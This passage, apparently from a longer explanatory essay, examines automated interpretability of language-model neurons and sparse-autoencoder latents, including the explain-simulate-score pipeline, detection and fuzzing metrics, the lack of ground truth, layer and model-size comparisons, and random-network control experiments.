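# Ground truth for interpretability methods: the case for labelled datasets of neuron functions

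## What automated explanations of neurons claim, and why they are hard to check

Automated interpretability (autointerp) uses one AI model to write short, plain-language descriptions of what the internal parts of another AI model respond to. A typical description is "names of months". Researchers want these descriptions because a language model has far too many parts for people to inspect by hand, and because its outputs may not reveal whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception. OpenAI gave both reasons in 2023, when it published a description and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, one of its older language models.

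For almost all of those neurons, researchers lack ground truth, meaning a known right answer that does not depend on the method under test. A description may sound sensible and score well but still be wrong. If two methods describe the same neuron differently, there is no agreed way to choose between the descriptions.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them using weights learned in training, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A neuron is one unit of a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output), and the number it produces is its activation. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron produces one activation per token.

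Some neurons have a plain meaning. For example, InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons in its early layers that activate when part of the image contains a curve. A property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, is called a feature. However, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, could not find a definition of the term that they were confident in. They considered calling any function of the input a feature, or any property that humans understand. They eventually defined a feature as any property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

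Few neurons in large language models are as easy to interpret as a curve detector. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to a single property and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. One explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons because the features have overlapping directions, which are fixed patterns of activation across many neurons. If this is right, each neuron is part of many patterns and activates for all of them.

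Researchers look for these directions by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network, to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and has its own activation on each token. In the SAEs studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), fewer than 60 latents are active at a time, out of 131,000 in one of the dictionaries.

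Latents often look more monosemantic than neurons, but nothing guarantees that a latent matches a feature of the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million latents. The model then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computation, so the reconstruction was missing information that mattered for prediction. Each latent also needs its own description, so researchers have more descriptions to check than they had with neurons.

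### Explain, simulate and score

The standard procedure comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). An explainer model writes descriptions of neurons in the subject model, which is the network under study, and a simulator model predicts the neurons' activations from those descriptions. The paper used GPT-2 XL as the subject model and GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator.

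An invented neuron makes the steps easier to follow because we define its true behaviour. This one activates on the names of months, twice as strongly when a day number comes just before the month, and faintly on the day number itself.

To describe a neuron, Bills and colleagues ran the subject model over 50,000 text excerpts and kept the 20 on which the neuron activated most, according to Atkinson and Feucht's class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024). The explainer receives these excerpts with the activation beside each token and writes a short summary of what they have in common. For the invented neuron, it might write "names of months".

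The simulator then receives this description and some further excerpts without their activations, such as "She left on 4 March" and "In June we rested." For each token, it assigns a probability to each activation level from 0 to 10, and the probability-weighted average serves as the prediction of how strongly the neuron activates.

| Token | Real activation | Activation predicted from "names of months" |
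|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 |
| left | 0 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| March | 6 | 10 |
| In | 0 | 0 |
| June | 3 | 10 |
| we | 0 | 0 |
| rested | 0 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 0 |

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two columns of numbers. Write aᵢ for the real activation on token i, sᵢ for the predicted activation, and ā and s̄ for the two averages. Then

score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² ]

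Here ā is 1 and s̄ is 2. The numerator is 70 and the two sums under the root are 36 and 160, so the score is 70 / √5760, or about 0.92. A score of 1 would mean that the predictions have a perfect positive linear relation to the activations, and a score of 0 that they have no linear relation. The correlation does not depend on the units of either column, so predictions on a 0 to 10 scale can be compared with activations on any other scale. With more excerpts, the procedure pools all the tokens, as in the table, and computes a single correlation.

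A score of 0.92 is very good by the standards of the field. OpenAI counted a neuron as well explained at 0.8 or above, and reported over 1,000 such neurons out of the 307,200. Yet the description misses half of what the neuron does, because it leaves out the day number, which doubles the activation. Given the better description "names of months, especially in dates", the simulator might predict 10 for "March" and 5 for "June", which would raise the score by only 0.07, to 0.99.

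A false description can score just as well. "Words for months and seasons" is wrong about this neuron, but it leads to the same ten predictions, and so the same score of 0.92, because neither excerpt mentions a season.

The score therefore depends a good deal on which excerpts the simulator receives. Neurons activate rarely, so a small random sample of text would contain few activations to predict. The usual remedy is to combine the excerpts that activate the neuron most with random ones. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that the published GPT-2 XL scores are based on ten excerpts per neuron, five of each kind. Paulo and colleagues accept that favouring the top excerpts introduces a bias, and explain the practice by the cost of scoring hundreds of excerpts instead. Simulation is still used, for example in *Building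 Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which applies it to SAE latents as one of four metrics.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed scores that need less compute and treat a description as a classifier, which should separate texts that activate a latent from texts that do not. They argue that this loses little information. A latent is inactive on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it activates, and much less from how strongly.

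In detection, a scoring model receives the description and a few excerpts and predicts whether the latent activates anywhere in each excerpt. EleutherAI, the research group where the method originated, sorted the activating excerpts by strength into ten bands, drew five from each, and added 20 random excerpts on which the latent was inactive. The scoring model received these in mixed batches of five.

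In fuzzing, the scoring model sees excerpts with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are correct. For the month neuron, a correct example would mark "March" in "She left on 4 March" and an incorrect one might mark "left". EleutherAI used five correctly and two incorrectly marked excerpts from each band. A description that names the right tokens but misses the context they need may score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so running both helps to show what the scoring model is relying on.

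Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70b, an open-weight model from Meta, would cost $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 by simulation, depending on how the simulator makes its predictions.

EleutherAI acknowledges that simulation, detection and fuzzing scores all lean towards recall, so they can favour descriptions that are too broad. Its example is a latent that activates on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every activation (high recall) but also many cases where the latent is inactive (low precision). The description "stop after don't" has high precision but low recall, because it misses the activations after "won't". Random text seldom contains "stop", so testing on it reveals few of the broad description's mistakes.

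Other metrics have the opposite bias. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses one called clarity, in which a model writes new texts from the description and the experimenters measure whether the unit activates on them. A slightly narrow description scores well on this metric, while a broad one scores badly. Which of two descriptions scores higher can therefore depend on the metric as well as on which one is true.

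EleutherAI compared its new scores with the older simulation score and found that the average of detection and fuzzing correlated with simulation at 0.61. It called this a sanity check and said it did not regard simulation as a "ground-truth" score either. Each available metric is a proxy for something nobody has measured, so comparing the metrics with each other is about as much as one can do.

### The ground-truth problem

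Jessica Rumbelow described the general difficulty in 2022. In a sense, ground truth for a network exists, because its architecture and weights determine exactly what it does, but people cannot read millions of weights. A statement like "this model classifies cats" is easy to read but leaves out nearly everything. Useful interpretations lie somewhere between these extremes, and nobody can measure how much precision they lose by being readable.

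In her example, two methods interpret the same cat classifier. One method's explanation is that the model identifies cats by their ears and whiskers, and the other's is that it uses eyes and tails. Both explanations are readable, but readability doesn't establish which is closer to what the model does.

Rumbelow argued that sanity checks can rule out bad methods but can't settle disagreements between methods that pass them. A method that returns the same answer whatever the network's weights are cannot be describing the network, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites work that found this fault in some popular methods. Five of the 18 metrics in a later study, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), pass its checks, but passing does not establish which of the five to believe.

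Checking whether an interpretation looks sensible is common but unreliable, because networks often rely on things a person would not. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* mentions image models that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. "Human fingers" would look like a silly description of part of a fish detector, but it could be correct.

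*DECODE* (2026) still lists the lack of ground-truth explanations for SAE latents as a basic obstacle. It notes that different explainers often produce contradictory descriptions of the same latent, and that different metrics give conflicting scores to the same description.

Researchers have used substitutes for ground truth. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) compares new descriptions with the ones OpenAI published. Because the published ones "are not ground truth", it mostly restricts the comparison to neurons with high simulation scores. This seems reasonable as a stopgap, but it is circular as a test of whether the scores can be trusted. Expert analyses are another possible reference, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that they can be subjective or incomplete, and that an AI system that appears to reproduce an expert's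 analysis may have memorised it.

Rumbelow suggested testing methods on something simple enough to understand completely. Her example is saliency maps, which score each element of an input by how much it contributed to the output. If the network is replaced with a function that adds up its inputs, the correct saliency of each element is the element's own value. Any difference between the map and the input is then an error, and the experimenter can see where it is.

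John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that this was about half the picture. He worried that success on toy problems may not carry over to real networks, whose structures are certainly more complex and may be complex in a different way. His larger point was that interpreting a network means taking some of its numbers *as* something, such as a representation of a car. The ground truth for a method that finds car representations is then a precise account of what a car is, which he calls its True Name. Toy problems have good ground truths because people already have such accounts of everything in them.

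Wentworth's objection seems to me to have no force for simple descriptions, but to be serious for the ones that matter most for safety. "Names of months" can be defined almost precisely. There are twelve names, and someone has to decide whether "may" counts in "you may go". Huang and colleagues faced a similar question with "years between 2000 and 2003", because English leaves it open whether the end points belong. They included them, and remarked that explanations often need explanations of their own. To test a description at all, they had to replace its meaning with a finite list of strings. That is workable for years and months, but nobody has such a list for a description like "deceptive intent", and it is not clear that more careful labelling would supply one.

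### Three claims in one description

An explanation can also be ambiguous even when its words are clear. "Names of months" could be a claim about what activates the neuron (the input claim), what the neuron causes (the effect claim), or what computation it performs (the mechanism claim).

The input claim is that the neuron activates on the names of months and nothing else. In Huang and colleagues' formal version, E is the set of strings that fit the description, and for every input q in the test set, the activation on q is above zero if and only if q is in E.

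The effect claim is that the activation changes what the model does later, for example by making a year more likely as the next token. This need not resemble the input claim. OpenAI points out that a neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or might add one to a count of sentences. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) shows a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but promotes the concept of war. Understanding the feature requires both its input and its effect, since it contributes to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

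Some units can be described briefly only by their effect on the model's output. EleutherAI found a latent that activates on function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern, but promotes "she", "her" and "herself". An explainer that receives only activating excerpts has little chance of explaining a latent like this.

Newer tools have begun to separate the two claims. *ADAG* (2026) uses one prompt to describe the text that makes a neuron activate and another to describe the continuations the neuron contributes to. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a prompt that sorts features into input features, output features and an abstract middle group that doesn't fit cleanly into either category.

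The mechanism claim concerns how the network produces the activation and how it then uses it. For example, researchers studied a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that had learned modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. They found that it used a method based on Fourier transforms rather than the ordinary arithmetic a person would use. The explanation "It adds the two numbers" would correctly describe every input and output but leave out this method.

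A high simulation score is evidence only for the input claim, because the score depends on the neuron's real and predicted activations and not on their effects later in the network. If someone set every weight leading out of the month neuron to zero, the neuron would no longer affect anything, but its activations on any given text would stay the same, and so would its score of 0.92. Bills and colleagues also defined an ablation score, which writes the predicted activations into the network and measures the change in its output, but it took a lot of compute and they relied mainly on the correlation. Detection and fuzzing have the same limitation as simulation, because they too depend only on where the unit activates.

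Networks can also behave alike on ordinary text while using different mechanisms. One network might activate on "4 March" because it checks for a numeral before the month, and another because it has memorised the common dates. The two would earn the same score on ordinary text, but only the first would activate on "93 March". OpenAI warned that high-scoring explanations from its own method could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text "since they are simply describing a correlation".

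The score is weaker evidence than it looks, even for the input claim. Excerpts chosen for their high activations mostly test the strongest responses, and *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that vision neurons can have several roles that the highest activations alone do not reveal. The choice of text also matters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a study of BERT, an early language model, in which people interpreted the same direction very differently depending on which dataset the examples came from.

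Huang and colleagues show how a partly false description can get a perfect score. If a neuron activates only on "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001", half of what the description covers is wrong. The top excerpts will contain "2000", which the description gets right, so the error can show up only if "2001" occurs in at least one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. In the other 99.5 per cent of cases, the description can score a perfect 1. They propose drawing the test strings from the description instead, so that about half of the positive examples contain "2001" and the error is easy to detect.

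## Scores from trained models: which layers, and what size of model

Every neuron in GPT-2 XL has a score, so researchers could compare whole layers as well as single neurons. The model has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, and most neurons scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht reported an average score of 0.147 at layer 10. About a thousand neurons scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI said most of these were not very interesting.

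The scores fell from the layers near the input to the later layers. They also fell as the subject model grew, a drop that Atkinson and Feucht describe with the word "plummet".

OpenAI suggested that the method may do badly on larger models because their later layers are harder to explain. This works only if how hard a neuron is to explain depends on the number of layers between it and the input. In that case, a 48-layer model would average lower scores than a 12-layer one, because three-quarters of its layers come after the twelfth. If relative depth matters instead (being halfway through the model, for example), larger models have no greater share of late neurons, and the lower scores on larger models need another explanation.

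Both trends may partly reflect the scoring method, because a score depends on the explainer, the simulator and the text as well as the network. OpenAI raised the scores without changing the network by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its explanations. It also found that more capable explainers scored higher on average. GPT-4's explanations were still worse than people's, so at least some of the low average score came from the explainer.

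Scores also depend on whether the unit being explained is a neuron or a direction. Bills and colleagues looked for directions in layer 10 that GPT-4 could explain better than it could explain neurons. They started from random directions, then alternated between having GPT-4 explain each direction and adjusting the direction to raise its score under that explanation. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5 per cent of the neurons. A layer whose neurons score badly may therefore still contain directions that score well. The result would be stronger with a random network as a control, because a search that maximises a score may find high scores even where there is little to explain.

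### Later results on depth

Two other studies also found that scores are lower in later layers. One applied a method called SASC to directions in BERT, as Atkinson and Feucht describe. SASC summarises the short phrases that most activate a direction, has a language model write new text to fit the summary, and measures how much more the new text activates the direction than unrelated text does.

The other is *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* by He, Wang and colleagues (2025), who studied Pythia-160M, a small research model with 12 layers. They trained a replacement for each attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each replacement has about 6,000 small heads that each write in a single direction, with 64 active on any token. They then scored 100 of these heads and 100 SAE latents at each layer, and both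 kinds of unit scored lower in deeper layers. The paper suggests that later units may be more polysemantic, or that autointerp may be poor at capturing long-range dependencies. The falling scores are consistent with either, so they don't show whether the cause is the network or the method.

Results on Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, show a much less clear pattern. The units are SAE latents from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) compared layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of Gemma-2-2B and found the highest scores at layers 10 and 15.

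Their score involves no written descriptions. GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000 pairs of stories, in which both stories concern the same subject but describe it in opposite ways (a supremely fast computer and a useless one, for example). CE-Bench averages each latent's activation over each story, which gives two lists of numbers, V₁ and V₂. It then rescales the differences and computes

score = max |V₁ − V₂| + max |(V₁ + V₂) − average of (V₁ + V₂)| − 0.25 × S

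where each maximum runs over all latents, the average runs over all story pairs, and S measures the sparsity of the dictionary. Because of the maxima, one latent that responds strongly to the contrast and one that responds strongly to the subject are enough for a high score on a pair. A layer could do well with a few responsive latents and thousands that nobody can describe.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, studied the same model with an agent, a language model that can run its own experiments and revise its answers. The agent examined 250 latents, 50 at each of layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24. For each latent, it described the input, the effect on the output, and the relation between them. The last description, which the paper calls the functional interpretation, received a score from 1 to 5. After revisions, the average score was 4.28 at layer 24 and between 3.86 and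 3.94 at the other four layers.

The pattern is different again in Gemma-2-9B. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a language model to write a description directly from a latent's direction, and rewarded it when another model could use the description to write text that activated the latent. They tested layers 4, 12, 20, 29 and 37, at roughly 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the model's depth. All three metrics were highest at 30 per cent depth and dipped at 50 per cent. Between 70 and 90 per cent depth, the input score stayed above 80 per cent while the output score fell to its lowest value.

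Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that earlier layers of vision models are more interpretable. They adapted the simulation score to images by dividing each image into 16 patches and having a model caption every patch. The explainer and simulator then worked from the captions. On photographs of birds, SAE latents from the image model DINOv2 averaged 0.299 at layer 2, 0.397 at layer 5, 0.297 at layer 8 and 0.349 at the final layer. Layer 5, one of the earlier layers, scored highest, but layer 2 scored lower than the final layer, so these results only weakly support a general rule. By a separate measure, the images that activate a latent were most similar to one another at layer 2.

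| Study | Units | What the score measures | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 XL neurons | Match between predicted and real activations | All 48 | Falls with depth |
| SASC, in Atkinson and Feucht | BERT directions | Activation on text written from the description | Early to late | Falls with depth |
| He, Wang and colleagues | Pythia-160M attention heads and SAE latents | Match between predicted and real activations | All 12 | Falls with depth |
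| Gulko and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B SAE latents | Strongest responses to contrasting stories | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | Highest at 10 and 15 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B SAE latents | Relation between input and output descriptions | 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 | Highest at 24 |
| He, Zhao and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B SAE latents | Activating text, input and output | 4, 12, 20, 29, 37 | Highest at 12, dip at 20; output lowest at 37 |
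| Chiaburu and colleagues | DINOv2 SAE latents | Match between predicted and real activations, from captions | 2, 5, 8, final | Highest at 5, no steady trend |

The sharpest conflict is between CE-Bench and the agent, because both studies used Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 16,000 latents from the same published suite. CE-Bench found the middle layers best, while the agent study found a layer close to the output best. Both results can be right, because CE-Bench measures how strongly the most responsive latents react to a contrast, and the agent's functional score measures how well a typical latent's input and effect fit together.

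Even within Liu and colleagues' study, the best layer depends on the score. After revision, the input descriptions were most accurate at layer 0, the output descriptions at layer 18, and the functional interpretations at layer 24. The latents inspected at layer 0 often captured pieces of words, capital letters or punctuation, which are easy to describe as inputs. Their effects on the output may be harder to describe because they pass through the rest of the network first.

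On that reasoning, output scores should improve towards the end of a model, but in SAEExplainer they got worse. A likely reason is that SAEExplainer writes one description per latent for both the input and output tests, and its training rewards only the activation of the latent. Liu and colleagues wrote separate input and output descriptions. Of the 215 latents for which both descriptions passed, they judged that 70.7 per cent had inputs and outputs with different meanings, so a single description would often do badly on one of the tests.

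### How a method can create a difference between layers

Suppose an early layer and a late layer each have 1,000 neurons, 500 of which have a simple function that a short description could capture. A method generates a description for every neuron and passes the neurons whose descriptions score above a threshold. It passes 90 per cent of the simple neurons in the early layer, but only 50 per cent in the late layer. In both layers it wrongly passes 10 per cent of the other neurons.

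| | Simple neurons passed | Other neurons passed | Total passed | Share of layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Late layer | 250 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 300 | 30% |

A researcher who sees only the last column would conclude that the late layer is less interpretable, although the two layers have exactly the same number of simple neurons. In general, if p is the share of simple neurons, r the rate at which the method recognises them, and f the rate at which it wrongly passes others, then

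observed share = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Many combinations give the same result. If the method worked equally well in both layers, but only 250 neurons in the late layer were simple, it would pass 225 of those and 75 of the other 750, again making 300. The error can also reverse the order of the layers. If 750 neurons in the late layer were simple and the method recognised half of them, it would pass 375 of those and 25 of the other 250, or 40 per cent of the layer. The late layer would then score lower than the early one despite having 50 per cent more simple neurons. To separate these cases, someone has to measure r and f at each layer, using neurons whose functions they already know.

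### Explainer ability

The recognition rate depends partly on the explainer. He, Zhao and colleagues compared explainers by having a language model write texts from each description and checking whether the texts activated the latent. At one layer of Gemma-2-9B, descriptions by GPT-4o-mini, the default explainer on the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, scored 21 per cent. GPT-5 scored 39 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40 and SAEExplainer scored 46. At a second layer the four scored 28, 49, 49 and 55 per cent, in the same order. The best and worst of the four differed by at least 25 points at each layer, while each explainer's scores differed by only 7 to 10 points between layers.

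An example in *SAEExplainer* shows how a latent's simple function can go unrecognised. GPT-5 described a latent from Llama-3.1-8B as responding to third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence written to fit this description, with verbs such as "checks" and "signs", did not activate it at all. SAEExplainer described the same latent as responding to film titles that contain the word "Hates", and a sentence with three such titles activated it strongly. A researcher with only the first description might have concluded that the latent was uninterpretable.

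A weak explainer can create a layer effect only if it is weaker at some layers than at others, because equal weakness would lower every layer's scores without changing their order. The best evidence of such a difference comes from Liu and colleagues, who recorded their agent's scores before and after it revised its descriptions.

To compute their output score, the agent amplifies a latent and records which next tokens become more or less likely. A model then judges which of these tokens fit the description. Suppose amplification raises the scores of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 1 and "of" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" covers 4 of the 5 points gained, so its output score is 0.8. The description "adjectives" covers the same 4 points but also covers "fierce", which lost a point, so it scores (4 − 1) / 5, or 0.6. The input score combines the share of texts fitting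 the description that activate the latent with the share of near-miss texts that do not.

| Layer | Input score, before → after | Output score, before → after | Functional score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.230 → 0.682 | 2.92 → 3.94 |
| 6 | 0.82 → 0.94 | 0.313 → 0.714 | 2.72 → 3.86 |
| 12 | 0.82 → 0.92 | 0.276 → 0.664 | 2.94 → 3.92 |
| 18 | 0.80 → 0.91 | 0.338 → 0.719 | 2.62 → 3.94 |
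| 24 | 0.79 → 0.94 | 0.468 → 0.697 | 3.68 → 4.28 |

Before revision, output scores at layer 24 were about twice those at layer 0, but afterwards they were almost equal. The model, dictionaries and latents stayed the same, so most of the original gap cannot have been a fixed property of the layers. Input scores were higher at layer 0, by 0.13 before revision and 0.02 after. A simpler method also produced a larger gap between layers than the agent did. On 100 latents, descriptions from a single round of token changes scored 0.108 at layer 0 and 0.461 at layer 24, while the agent's descriptions of the same latents scored 0.637 and 0.733.

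There are reasons to be careful with this result. The agent revised its descriptions in response to the same scores that Liu and colleagues report, and stopped once all of them passed. It therefore spent its effort where the scores were low, which tends to even them out. It could also change the strength and position of the intervention, so in some cases the test changed along with the description. DeepSeek-V4-Pro served as both the agent's language model and the judge. When GPT-5.6 Sol rejudged the final output descriptions, the two models agreed in 87.1 per cent of cases on whether a description passed. This is reassuring about the choice of judge, but it doesn't address the other problems.

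The result is still good evidence that part of a layer effect can come from the explainer or the test. It does not show that all of it does, because the gap in functional scores between layers 0 and 24 only shrank from 0.76 to 0.34. He, Zhao and colleagues compared five sources of descriptions at two layers of Gemma-2-27B, and all five scored far better at the same layer. GPT-5's descriptions, for example, scored 35 per cent at that layer and 19 per cent at the other. This could be a real difference between the layers, or a weakness that all five explainers share.

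### Context, choice of text and activation rate

Late layers may look worse because their units depend on more context than the method provides. Liu and colleagues found an example in a latent at layer 18. They fed the model each of 255,994 vocabulary tokens on its own, and the latent did not activate on any of them, so anyone who tested only single tokens would have called it inactive. When they put the word "Despite" before each token, the latent activated on 39, including "flawless" and "reassurance".

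The agent requested further scans for only five of the 100 latents in this experiment, all at layer 18 and none at layer 24. So the need for context may differ between layers without simply growing with depth. SASC faces a similar difficulty because it builds its summaries from short phrases, and Atkinson and Feucht note that its success depends heavily on their length. Its scores fall in BERT, possibly because units in later layers need longer phrases.

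The choice of text within a dataset also matters, because the top excerpts may miss much of what a unit does. For another latent at layer 18, the 45 examples available on Neuronpedia mostly featured the English word "the". A scan of the vocabulary found 22 other tokens that activated the latent, none of which appeared in the examples. They included the Italian "nella" ("in the") and related words in several languages. A description based on Italian words like this got a perfect input score. If top excerpts leave out more at some layers than at others, a comparison of layers will partly reflect those omissions.

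How often a unit activates also changes how hard the test is. Suppose the five random excerpts in a simulation test contain 320 tokens in total. A neuron that activates on one token in 100 will activate about three times in them, and the simulator has to predict where from the description. A neuron that activates on one token in 10,000 has about a 3 per cent chance of activating at all, so its activations in the random excerpts are nearly always all zero, which almost any specific description would lead the simulator to predict. The test is therefore harder for layers whose neurons activate more often, even with the same number of excerpts.

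In the vision study, activation rates affected which units received a score. Besides SAE latents, Chiaburu and colleagues scored individual dimensions of DINOv2's own activations. They left out units whose real and simulated activations were all zero, because the correlation was undefined. This excluded 2 units at the final layer, 127 at layer 8, 167 at layer 5 and 181 at layer 2. Layer 2 had the highest average score of the four, at 0.297, but their procedure selects 200 units per layer, so that average covers only about 19 units, which are probably unusual.

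### Differences between dictionaries

When the units are SAE latents, the scores also depend on the dictionary. Gulko and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found that wider ones scored higher. They take this as evidence that a small dictionary has to merge distinct features. This is plausible, but their score uses the largest response over all latents, and the largest of 65,000 responses tends to exceed the largest of 4,000 even when the responses are no higher on average. The wider dictionaries also differed in sparsity, which directly affects the score.

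Comparing scores across layers can mislead even when every dictionary has the same width. If layer 20 represents many more features than layer 0, a dictionary of 16,000 latents might be wide enough for layer 0 and too narrow for layer 20. Latents at layer 20 would then merge unrelated features and score badly, and a researcher could mistake a shortage of latents for a property of the layer. Choosing a suitable width for each layer would require knowing how many features it represents, which is one of the things researchers hope to learn from the dictionaries.

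The type of SAE can matter more than the layer. Chiaburu and colleagues trained three types on the final layer of DINOv2 with the same bird photographs. A standard SAE averaged 0.349, one that keeps a fixed share of latents active averaged 0.162, and one that selects latents one at a time averaged 0.348. The largest difference between types is almost twice the largest difference between layers in their study. Sparsity does not explain this in any simple way, because about 50 per cent of latents were active in the first SAE, 20 per cent in the second and 0.8 per cent in the third.

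The explainer had an effect of similar size. Chiaburu and colleagues tested several models on the standard SAE, using each as both explainer and simulator. The average score ranged from 0.201 with the smallest model to 0.354 with a model of 12 billion parameters, while the largest, with 26 billion, averaged 0.327. They concluded that it is not entirely clear how far a low score reflects the SAE's concepts, since captioning, explanation and simulation can all introduce errors. The same caution applies to the differences they found between layers.

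### Models that differ in more than size

All of these problems also affect comparisons between models, which have further problems of their own. OpenAI found that models trained with different activation functions (the nonlinear step that produces a neuron's output) had higher explanation scores. Two models of the same size can therefore score differently, and a comparison across sizes isolates the effect of size only if the architecture stays fixed. The training text, the amount of training and the number of layers can also change as models grow. Researchers have also used human raters to study scale in vision models, but that evidence does not show whether a fall in automated scores comes from the network or from the method.

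The explainer's limited ability makes the size trend especially hard to interpret. OpenAI used the same procedure for subject models of different sizes. If larger models have more neurons with specific functions, such as responding to one programming library or one legal phrase, a fixed explainer might recognise fewer of them. The average score would then fall even if just as many neurons had a single function. Larger models may also have more polysemantic neurons. The scores are consistent with both explanations, because a vague description and a polysemantic neuron can each produce a low correlation.

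*SAEExplainer* includes two Gemma models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and its results show that such a comparison can settle little about model size. With the default descriptions from GPT-4o-mini, the share of written texts that activated the latent was as follows.

| Subject model | Latents in dictionary | First layer tested | Second layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 16,000 | 21% | 28% |
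| Gemma-2-27B | 131,000 | 38% | 16% |

The larger model did better at the first layer tested and worse at the second, so the direction of the size effect depends on the layer. Its dictionary is also about eight times as wide, and Gulko and colleagues' results suggest that this alone could raise its scores. For SAEExplainer's own descriptions, the larger subject model also had the larger explainer, because He, Zhao and colleagues built each explainer from the instruction-tuned version of its subject model. OpenAI, by contrast, used GPT-4 to explain subject models of every size.

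## Control experiments on the scoring methods

Comparing layers or models by their scores assumes that a high score reflects something the network has learned. Control experiments test this by removing what the score is supposed to measure. For example, an experimenter can replace the learned weights with random numbers, or give the scoring model the wrong description. If the score barely changes, it was mostly measuring something else.

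### Random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with wholly or mostly random weights. They made several versions of each Pythia model, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent individual tokens. A third version used the weights from before training.

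For each version, they trained SAEs at several layers and sampled 100 latents per SAE. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote the descriptions and scored them by fuzzing. The results are AUROC values (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which give the probability that the scoring model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

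In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. In a different control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise every time the token occurred, and scores fell to near chance. Fuzzing can therefore detect that a latent has no describable pattern, but it often can't detect that a network is untrained.

The likely reason is that a random network still treats the same word consistently. One of the untrained models had a latent that activated on "papers", and one of the re-randomised models had a latent that activated on "small". "The word 'papers'" would be a true description of the first latent and would deserve a high score as an input claim. The experiment shows that a true description may reflect only the words in the text and nothing that the network learned. It doesn't show that high-scoring descriptions are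 false.

The overlap was weaker in the smallest models, where random versions scored relatively low, and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which scores did distinguish trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and a study of chess models in which SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks. They suggest that language is unusual because many of its concepts are rare and coincide with particular words. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

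Scores rose with model size in every version except the noise control, including the versions with random weights. A score can therefore rise with model size even when none of the models has learned anything. The dictionaries also grew with the models, and Heap and colleagues suspect that latents in a larger dictionary are more specific and so easier to describe. In the models with up to 410 million parameters, scores also fell at later layers in both trained and random versions.

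One measure did separate the two. For each latent, Heap and colleagues took the excerpts with the highest activations and computed the share pᵢ of the total activation that fell on each distinct token i. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

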